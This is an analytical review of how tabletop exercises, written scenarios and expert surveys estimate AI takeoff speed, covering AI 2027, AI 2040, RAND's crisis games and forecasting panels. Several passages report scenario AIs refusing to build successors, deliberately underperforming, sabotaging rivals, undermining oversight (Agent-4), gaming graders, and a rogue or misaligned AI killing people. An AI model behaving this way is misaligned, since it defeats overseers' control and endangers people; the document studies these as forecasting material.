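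The first variant resembles *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* offers this plan as a recommendation, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay released with it, calls it a wish list, so the ten-year delay is part of a proposal. One reader objected that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. The organisers of the game cast a president who already holds that view, so the game tests what such a president could get other countries to accept, not whether leaders will adopt the view.

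The year 2030 is also later than the date in *AI 2027*. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that its median dates were somewhat later. A takeoff that starts two years later can still last nine months, so the exercise could keep its rounds and change only their dates.

### Games that informed the forecast they follow

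Tabletop exercises helped shape *AI 2027* before other exercises began to follow its timetable. *AI 2027* reports that about 25 exercises informed the scenario, along with feedback from more than 100 people. Elsewhere on the same website, the AI Futures Project puts the number of exercises at "more than a dozen", perhaps because that page is older.

This makes it easy to count the same belief twice. Suppose a forecaster believes takeoff will last nine months. She runs 25 games at that speed, and in most of them superintelligence arrives on schedule. She writes a scenario informed by the games, then runs 30 more that follow the scenario. Her scenario and game records now all give nine months, but she has no more evidence for that figure than she had before the first game.

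AI 2027 drew on trends in computing power, expert feedback and experience inside OpenAI as well as the exercises, and was published with separate forecasts to support its dates. The exercises probably affected the scenario's politics more than its numerical forecasts. Most sessions end with superintelligence, but this doesn't confirm the forecast, because the organisers started those sessions with a superhuman coder, a stolen copy in China and a schedule on which superintelligence was months away. The sessions that ended without superintelligence would be more informative, because players had to do something to prevent it.

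Adler and Mowshowitz, who have both played the game, are also among the many readers the organisers thank for reviewing the scenario before publication. Mowshowitz says his notes on the draft were minor, and there is nothing improper in asking informed people to comment. But a player who finds the timetable realistic may have helped to write it, or may have learned what to consider realistic from an earlier session.

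### Brakes the forecast left out

The organisers have a good reply to the charge of circularity: a game can improve a forecast without confirming it. When a dozen people pursue their own goals within a timetable, one of them may find a factor the forecasters overlooked that would slow or speed up development. The forecasters can then add it to their estimate.

The best documented example is an AI that declines to build its successor. AI 2027 depends on each generation of AI helping to create the next. In one exercise, however, all the AIs were misaligned and basically refused, because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. They faced the same problem as their human developers but were more cautious. In another session, the American AI stopped working on new capabilities until people it trusted were in power, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.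 In a third, an AI with good values announced that it was deliberately underperforming. This horrified the Western players, who took it for a sign of misalignment. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been trying to give the world a smooth transition.

These refusals interrupt the feedback loop that makes the forecast takeoff so short. People who discussed them online disagreed about how much they would slow it. An AI may reason that if it refuses, a rival company's AI will go ahead, which is the same argument that keeps human developers racing. Companies also have reason to favour AIs that believe their safety methods work. And a system slightly smarter than people might find out how to make its successor safe, and then it would have no reason to refuse. But one commenter argued that more capable AIs would see the danger more clearly than people do and would be better at coordinating.

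The effect of a refusal also depends on how concentrated the AIs are. If three companies' AIs each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, all three would refuse only one time in eight. In the "Optimal China" game, however, AIs running in OpenAI's data centres made up about a fifth of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. A refusal by that group alone would have taken a large share of the world's computing power out of AI research.

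Including refusal in a forecast requires estimates of how likely it is and how long it would last. If it had a 10 per cent chance of adding ten months, the average takeoff would become one month longer. The game can't supply either number, because whether an AI refuses depends partly on its starting values, which come from the designers' list and a roll of the dice. One participant, whose AI had cared about human flourishing, thought the session unrealistic because it began with an optimistic mix of values. An organiser recounted the first refusal as an anecdote and gave no revised estimate. The exercise has therefore identified something that might slow takeoff, but its effect in months has yet to be documented.

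Forecasters could test the idea outside the game, for instance by checking whether current AI systems ever hold back when a developer asks them to help train a successor. This would give evidence about AI systems themselves rather than about what a thoughtful player imagines an AI would do.

### Online versions

A four-hour session for 14 people reaches far fewer people than *AI 2027* did, and in 2025 the organisers looked for a developer to build an online game. Their appeal for applicants, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, set the goal of eventually getting millions of people to play through a takeoff. Language models could play the other characters, so nobody would need to facilitate. One volunteer asked where to find a description of the existing exercise, having found very little about its mechanics in the published summary. An online version would have to turn the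 facilitator's judgements into code or written instructions, which would let outsiders see by how many months a blockade or a broken treaty changes the timetable.

Other groups have built their own games. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes The Endgame, which D. Scott Phoenix previewed in Berkeley with about 40 players and a game master who resolves their actions. Contrary Research offers a simulation for five teams in a world inspired by AI 2027. It uses no dice. An AI game master processes all the teams' decisions at once and narrates the results. No human has to make rushed rulings, but the language model determines how much a team's action slows the technology. A model trained on internet text may well have been trained on AI 2027 and the arguments about it, in which case the forecast could influence the pace even if the designers never wrote it into the rules.

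## Crisis exercises set at one moment

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises place players in a crisis involving advanced AI and ask what the US government should do. The designers decide what AI can do at that moment. Players don't buy further advances or watch the AI improve on a forecast timetable, so they can concentrate on what a government would need to know and how quickly it would have to act.

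The organisers don't claim to know when AGI will arrive. When an interviewer in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) asked Jim Mitre, who directs the division responsible for the exercises, how AI was most likely to develop over the next five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." RAND still treats AGI as a "technically credible possibility" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* and wants the government to prepare for it.

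In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that crises are worth rehearsing because the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the US government will probably make most of its policy in response to incidents rather than in advance. RAND had used the same "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes another use, an exercise about information warfare during a conflict with Iran that RAND ran in six versions in the first half of 1995.

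### A meeting of the Principals Committee

The standard exercise simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in emergencies. Between 10 and 16 players act as its members, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss what the government should aim for and consider courses of action proposed by their fictional staff. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. They recommend a response to the president and review their advice from the first turn. In some sessions they also work backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented it.

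The designers write both turns beforehand, so nobody has to rule on what the players' advice achieves. If the players recommend sabotaging a Chinese laboratory in the first turn, the second turn still follows the script. Nobody plays China, and all the players advise the same president. This makes the exercise closer to what Avin called scenario planning than to a wargame between opposing teams.

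RAND intends every scenario to be both an acute crisis and a signpost, an event that marks a step towards transformative AI. It sets the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and politics are otherwise much as they are today. Smith and colleagues chose a near date because AI was improving rapidly and they wanted to explore what a near-term crisis could look like.

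By October 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who wrote about the series for RAND. At two hours each, that is an average of 13 or 14 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page has since put the number of simulations in the hundreds. The game counts in later RAND reports can't simply be added up to check this total. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) and *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* each cover 26 games, but some games probably appear in both because they share a scenario.

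### Two Moonshots and two claims about speed

Two Moonshots is the scenario that bears most directly on pace. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. Girven writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with the combination of technical and geopolitical uncertainty. Players across the series have also included researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

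The players had to decide how far to believe each claim. China's 12 months is a target, so the intelligence report could be right about it even if the programme later missed it. The American company is describing something that has already happened, but it has an interest in being believed because it wants the government's help. The players concluded that the government needs to build the capacity to understand advanced AI development at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies as the technology becomes more powerful.

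Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require AI to perform every intellectual task at human level or better, while others emphasise its ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. Believing the company's claim implies a fast takeoff only under the second definition, so a player who uses the first can believe it and still expect superintelligence to take decades. Two players could therefore agree on every fact in the briefing and give the president opposite advice about urgency.

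Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. They wanted a way to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. That depends partly on takeoff speed. Suppose China reaches AGI six months after the United States, and progress from AGI to superintelligence is steady. In a one-year takeoff, the United States is halfway to superintelligence when China reaches AGI. In a ten-year takeoff, it is only 5 per cent of the way, and China has nine and a half years to catch up.

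The players also differed in their attitudes to risk. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. These recommendations would push the pace of AI in opposite directions, but the exercise ends before anyone estimates by how many months.

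### What was holding the companies back

The players also debated what limited AI companies' progress. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified opportunities to give companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These recommendations suggest that the players saw money, electricity and data as important limits on the pace of AI. Bartels's system exploration games are designed to draw out such beliefs.

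The remedies would take effect at very different speeds. The government could perhaps hand over data within weeks. But if a power station took four years to approve and build, and looser rules cut that to three, its electricity would still arrive two years after the Chinese programme's 12-month deadline. Looser rules make sense as a recommendation from a player who doubts the programme will meet that deadline or expects competition to continue long after AGI, but would do little for someone who expects the race to be over in a year. If RAND asked players when each recommendation would take effect, the answers might show what takeoff speeds they were assuming.

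The debate is weaker evidence about what limits AI. The fictional staff proposed courses of action, so a recommendation may have been popular partly because it was on their list. Officials may also be drawn to bottlenecks that a government knows how to relieve, such as restrictive energy rules, rather than ones it can't remove by order, such as the lack of a better training method.

### Crises that move in days

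In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, the dangerous AI already exists, so players don't have to judge how soon it will arrive. The scenario opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

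The players' main question was who had attacked them. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would require the United States to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. An attack by a rogue AI would instead require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The government would find it very difficult to do both, so the players wanted to be able to trace an attack quickly. They also wanted to set up a back channel to China beforehand, because international cooperation would be hard to organise in the time available.

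Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so widely. But the designers had decided how far it would spread in a week. If they had made the same spread take six months, the players might have had time to isolate many of the vulnerable systems.

In the Cyber Surprise scenario, the speed of events affected how much risk players would take. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's six sessions, describes a Chinese AI system that repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies begin losing their access to Chinese networks. Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the system or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and several called the situation "use-it-or-lose-it". The players had no reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable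 American models had progressed. Officials who believe time is running out can therefore escalate before anyone has checked whether that belief is true.

Uncertainty about the size of an advance also mattered in Viral Uplift, a scenario in which AI has helped create a virus that causes a pandemic. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises with 119 participants. Players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought AI merely increased existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally.

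### What a fixed moment makes possible

An exercise that covers one crisis fits into two hours and needs no preparation from players, so RAND can run it often and with people who have little time. RAND completed its first 52 runs in about a year, whereas the 43 games in the Intelligence Rising study took almost four years. In one run of Robot Insurgency, all 11 players were current or former government officials, and three of them were principals, the rank the exercise simulates. Their reactions are better evidence of how a real committee might behave than the reactions of students playing ministers.

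Because every group starts from nearly the same briefing, RAND can also compare their answers. If one group recommends a treaty and another sabotage, earlier moves in the game can't explain the difference, but the mix of players might. Of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. One group of 12 had no principals and nine junior analysts. The designers also made small changes to the scenario and the proposed courses of action between runs. Agreement among such different groups is therefore easier to interpret than disagreement.

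The players' agreement may also reflect how RAND chose them. It invited officials whose work involved AI policy or whose agencies AGI might affect, along with people who had shown an interest in AI or whom its own experts recommended. They probably take AGI more seriously than officials in general.

### Why the exercises can't measure takeoff

These exercises don't play out a series of capability gains, so there is no interval between AGI and superintelligence to measure. Two Moonshots would run the same way whether a real takeoff lasted nine months or twenty years. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate RAND game that explores the development and deployment of AGI.

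Some conclusions in the after-action reports still sound like findings about pace. In nearly every one of RAND's 26 economic games, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers far faster than retraining programmes could respond. But RAND describes every game in the series as presenting a future "in which advances in AGI outpace governance", so the scenario invited players to consider that speed. Their view that retraining programmes work slowly came from their own knowledge, and it deserves more weight because former officials have direct experience of the programmes.

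The exercises are more informative about which evidence officials would ask for. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 players acted as cabinet members in a government that had backed a fictional AI model, which criminals were exploiting. The players had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They also debated whether the pace and scale of the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance.

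The European officials and the players in Two Moonshots both wanted governments to be able to judge AI systems themselves. The designers had put both groups in situations where information about the systems was missing, which made the request likely. But an independent test would show only what a model can do at the time. To judge how soon a much better model might follow, officials would also need to know how much AI was speeding up the developer's research, which Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to track.

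RAND makes fairly modest claims for the reports. Girven says the purpose of the exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues offer an "initial view" of the issues policymakers may face, and say their list of desired capabilities covers only what came up in the sessions. They want many more runs of each scenario before they judge which policies are best. The lists also involve interpretation, because notetakers recorded needs that players implied as well as those they stated. For the 26 economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes and reviewed the results for accuracy.

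Girven makes a larger claim, that the exercises reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates. To show this, RAND would need to define a good decision beforehand and give similar groups the same crisis at different speeds, for example with a Chinese deadline of 12 months for some and five years for others. Smith and colleagues already propose a related comparison, in which future players of Robot Insurgency could trace the attack quickly. A new version of Two Moonshots could give some groups a verified progress multiplier for the American company, to test whether better evidence about pace changes their advice to the president.

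## Written scenarios at one speed and at several

A written scenario can follow a takeoff from beginning to end, whereas RAND's crisis exercises cover only one moment in it. A scenario has no players to speed up or slow down events, so its writers set the pace. Some write a single history stage by stage, asking at each point what would probably happen next. Others write several histories that range from stagnation to an intelligence explosion, and usually decline to say which is most likely.

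### Asking when the date would change

In March 2024, Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027, and Griffin described a workshop that uses a staged story to question people about pace. Participants worked on a scenario with five stages, ending in superintelligence, and reviewed it in groups of three. They also considered what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen the scenario come true through a given stage. The median is the date by which a person thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived.

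The next table shows invented answers from two participants, Ana and Ben, to an invented scenario.

| What they have seen come true | Ana's median date for superintelligence | Ben's median date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2045 | 2045 |
| Reliable coding assistants in 2025 | 2044 | 2041 |
| AI that does a day's work unaided in 2026 | 2042 | 2037 |
| AI that does nearly all AI research in 2027 | 2029 | 2036 |
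| AI better than the best human researchers in 2028 | 2029 | 2035 |

An ordinary survey would show that Ana and Ben agree on 2045, but not that their takeoff speeds differ by a factor of more than four. Ana doubts that anyone will automate AI research soon, but thinks superintelligence would follow about two years after somebody did. Her date hardly changes until AI takes over AI research, when it moves 13 years earlier. Ben expects superintelligence nine years after the automation of research, perhaps because he thinks chips or experiments would still hold developers back. His date moves earlier mostly during the first two stages.

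Each fall may be partly due to how early a stage arrived rather than what it contained. An organiser could check this by asking Ana to suppose that AI takes over research in 2035 instead of 2027. If she then answers 2037, her estimate of a two-year takeoff doesn't depend on when the takeoff begins.

The answers can also expose contradictions. If Ana gives the scenario a 20 per cent chance of coming true as far as automated research, she should give superintelligence by 2029 at least a 10 per cent chance. If she has said 3 per cent, she needs to change one of her answers. A later variant of the workshop added forecasts of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Participants can use these scores to tell whether a vaguely worded stage has arrived.

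### How the AI 2027 team wrote its story

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then started over, many times, until they had a history they found plausible.

The team took the growth of computing power directly from a separate forecast. They also used a takeoff calculation to help choose the milestones and the progress multiplier at each one. They later said they had used it mostly as a check and couldn't clearly remember how much it had changed the speed of the story. The pace of AI 2027 therefore comes partly from calculation and partly from the writers' judgement.

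The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose coding agents speed up its research. In 2027 the company goes from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, with only months between milestones. Its fourth generation of AI, Agent-4, appears to obey but quietly undermines oversight and prepares to shape its successor's goals. The story then splits according to whether the company presses on or slows down.

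In the "race" ending, people trust the AI a little more every week that nothing terrible happens. By 2030 it is covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and midway through that year it uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone because people are in its way. In the "slowdown" ending, which TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025) summarises, the company switches to AI designs whose reasoning people can read and brings in outside researchers. It builds a superintelligence that answers to a committee of company leaders and government officials. China has a weaker, misaligned superintelligence by then, and the United States offers a deal that includes resources in space.

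Both endings lead to superintelligence, so they differ much more in who controls the AI than in how fast it improves. Neither shows how governments might handle a ten-year takeoff.

### The most likely year and the median year

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as "something like our mode", meaning roughly the outcome they considered most likely. But their median dates for AGI were later than 2027, because AGI could be delayed for a very long time but can't arrive before today.

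The same difference can make a staged story too fast. Suppose a takeoff has three stages, and each has a 60 per cent chance of taking 3 months and a 40 per cent chance of taking 12. A writer who picks the likelier duration every time gets a takeoff of 9 months. That is the most likely single history, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of happening. In the other 78 per cent of cases, at least one stage is slow and the takeoff lasts 18 months or more. Each of the writer's choices is reasonable, but her total is half the 18-month median that her own probabilities imply.

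AI 2027 is less exposed to this problem than it first appears. By the team's account, takeoff in the story starts earlier than their median date, but the pace of events during 2027 is roughly their median guess.

### AI 2040 and its chosen decade

AI 2040, the same group's plan for delaying superintelligence, forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing decisive. The year 2040 is a target, though one that the AI Futures Project considers plausible enough to aim for. Larsen was describing a goal rather than a model's output when he told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

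The plan in AI 2040 slows AI by interrupting the feedback loop between AI and AI research. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox explain that the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Researchers then spend about a decade learning to make AI safe. The feedback loop in this scenario is strong and governments hold it back, so the decade is not an estimate of how long a takeoff would last if the loop were naturally weak.

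Society still changes very fast in AI 2040. In the group's economic model, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 per cent a year. By the middle of the decade, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The scenario is therefore slow only in its approach to superintelligence.

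A consultant the group paid to criticise its drafts thought AI 2040 was an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations. Its writers left out events they considered undesirable and some they considered unrealistic, so readers can't tell whether they think 2040 is the best date for superintelligence or just the latest one politicians might accept. The consultant had advised them to remove every date after the deal, because the pace from then on would depend on unpredictable things such as progress in safety research and what citizens vote for. This advice seems right as far as evidence goes. The dates make the plan easier to follow, but they would be the first thing to change if anyone carried it out.

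### From a plateau to a takeoff

A set of scenarios can show readers several speeds without requiring them to accept any one. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

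The Centre for Future Generations built its set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into ten storylines, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts.

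Some of the discarded combinations show what the team believed about pace. The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not make AI a national security priority unless it was improving very quickly. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It also means policymakers can't use the set to prepare for an arms race over AI that is improving slowly.

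The yes-or-no format captures little about takeoff speed. The answer on automated research is "yes" if AI can make the whole process at least three times faster. Speedups of 3 and 30 therefore get the same answer, although research that would take people 36 months takes 12 months with the first and about five weeks with the second. The team considered a separate question about an extremely fast takeoff, from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, but left it out of the nine questions because they thought such a takeoff would mostly affect the chance of misalignment.

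In Plateau, developers run short of good data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. Early in 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending the result is disappointing and investors pull out. In the other it works, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. Plateau, the slowest scenario in the set, therefore includes a sudden jump in capability. In Diplomacy, AI improves quickly until a major incident slows growth in training compute. A government could reverse that political slowdown, but it couldn't end the technical one in Plateau by ordering a better training method.

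After drafting the stories, the team gave each scenario a yearly growth rate for the compute used in the largest training run. The last column below shows what each rate would produce if it held for five years.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in compute | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | 98 times |
| Big AI | 3 times | 243 times |
| Diplomacy and Arms Race | 3.25 times | 363 times |
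| Takeoff | 3.5 times | 525 times |

The team also assumed that growth would slow over time, most sharply in Plateau, so the real gaps between their scenarios are wider. For automated research they used RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks on which the best system had scored 0.75 in 2024. They raised the score by up to about 0.1 a year in gradual scenarios and up to about 0.25 in faster ones, and expected the test to stop being informative at about 1.7. At those maximum rates, AI would reach 1.7 in nine and a half years in the gradual scenarios and in less than four in the faster ones. The team describes the numbers as illustrations of the stories, so the numbers aren't evidence that either speed is realistic.

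The fast end of the set is not independent of AI 2027 either. The team compared its growth rates with the growth of 3.4 times a year in AI 2027's compute forecast, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts, so any agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

### The British government's three trajectories

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, sorts five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It replaces a set that the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. For that earlier set, five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

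In the two slowed scenarios, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. In the two where progress continues, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the only take-off scenario, leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs happen within a few years.

These trajectories differ in how far AI has come by a fixed year, so they don't specify how long the takeoff lasts. A scenario in which AGI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence three months later would count only as continued progress. The office does warn that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough.

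Even Slow Burn, the slowest scenario, assumes considerable progress. Progress slows only after 2028, and AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The lowest capability score in the set still describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. The office leaves out British government action so that officials can test their own policies against each future. Policies must respond to a fixed pace in these scenarios, whereas in *AI 2040* government action determines the pace.

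### Why the sets come without probabilities

The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously.

Both sets would be hard to convert into probabilities. Probabilities must add up to 100 per cent across outcomes that don't overlap and that cover every possibility. The British scenarios can overlap, and the world could move from one into another. The Centre for Future Generations' team left out some futures for reasons other than likelihood, such as one with powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, which seemed less useful for planning.

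Counting scenarios is not a reliable way to estimate the chance of a take-off, because the result depends on how many scenarios or trajectories the office chose to write. Giving the five British scenarios equal weight would put the chance at 20 per cent, while giving the three trajectories equal weight would put it at 33 per cent.

Someone therefore has to ask for probabilities separately. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risks, tried this with four scenarios set in 2030. About 20 people took part in their workshop, but only five or six answered each question on average. The two organizations warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

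### The panel question on slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has put the question to a much larger panel of more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" whose past predictions were unusually accurate, and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results.

Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI can write prize-winning novels and finish years of research in days or weeks. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

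The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate progress. But the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

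Suppose a panelist thinks that 90 per cent of her colleagues would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20 per cent would choose it even if it weren't. If she gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, she should predict an average vote of 34 per cent. If she predicts 23 per cent instead, she must give rapid progress a chance of only about 4 per cent. But if she thought nobody would choose "rapid" by mistake, the same prediction would imply a chance of about 26 per cent. The published figure is therefore consistent with either probability. Some panelists probably also misread the question, and at least one has admitted doing so.

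The institute corrected its wording. Its researchers defended the design, saying that they can score a predicted vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as probabilities. titotal recommended asking for both a predicted vote and a probability.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, also objected that the slow scenario already includes a great deal of progress. Panelists who expected AI to stall had to choose it, and its position at the bottom of the scale may have made it look like a cautious estimate. One of the institute's researchers replied that "best matching" covers slower futures too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both may be right, in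 which case the 28 per cent combines people who expect steady improvement with people who expect almost none.

A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), avoided the problem of votes by asking economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public for their own probabilities of similar slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 per cent chance, leaving 38.6 per cent for slow progress.

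Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what capable AI would do to it, rather than of how fast AI would improve. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect the American economy to grow by about 3.5 per cent a year. *AI 2040* has average wealth growing about twenty times as fast before superintelligence exists. The economists and the *AI 2040* team could therefore agree about the speed of AI progress and still describe very different decades.

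The panel's more recent answers about AGI give another reason to doubt that 23 per cent was a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying 80 per cent by 25 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks nine years earlier, so it should probably be less likely than that. The comparison is rough, because the AGI figures are medians based on a strict definition, while the 23 per cent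 is an average based on which scenario was the "best match".

None of these figures is an estimate of takeoff speed, since the questions concern how capable AI will be in a given year or when it will reach one milestone. The panel could get closer to such an estimate with the conditional question from Lifland and Griffin's workshop. It could ask its experts when they would expect superintelligence if AI took over AI research in 2028, and when they would expect it if that happened in 2035. Their answers would separate the length of the takeoff from its starting date, which neither the scenario sets nor the existing panel questions do.

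## How the one-year takeoff in AI 2027 was calculated

The length of the takeoff in AI 2027 comes from a separate calculation. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimated how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence. Their median estimate was about one year. The estimate therefore applies to a world in which AI takes over coding early, and a later start might lead to a takeoff of a different length.

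In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder and four months before the calculation's median date of April 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecast after setting the story's dates. They were so uncertain that they considered those dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

They also assumed that the company gets no more compute for training during the takeoff, so all the progress comes from software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable AI. They focused on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity.

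### The milestones and the method

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder by how much compute it needs and how fast it works, as well as by its skill. With 5 per cent of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Such a system can build and run experiments, but people may still have to decide which ones are worth running.

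The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at the whole job of AI research and has the same advantages in speed and numbers. The one after that is a superintelligent AI researcher, which leads the best human researcher by twice as much as that human leads the company's median researcher. Superintelligence requires a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

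AI 2027's *Research* page explains how to estimate the time between milestones. The forecaster estimates how long people would take to reach the next milestone without help from AI, divides that by the progress multiplier, and does the same for each later milestone. The table below gives the estimates.

| Step | Years for humans alone (median and 80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time (median) |
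|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The three calendar times add up to about nine months rather than a year, because the medians of lopsided distributions don't add up to the median of the total.

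### How long humans alone would need

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered three cases for the step from coder to researcher. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for AI. They gave a 55 per cent chance that it would need new training environments, such as ones where the AI manages a research team. They thought people would take about two years to build these if they required no extra compute, and about five if they did. They gave the remaining 30 per cent to a scientific obstacle, such as a need for AI that learns from much less data, which they thought would also take about five years to overcome. They compared this with the decade of progress in game-playing AI that followed AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human Go players.

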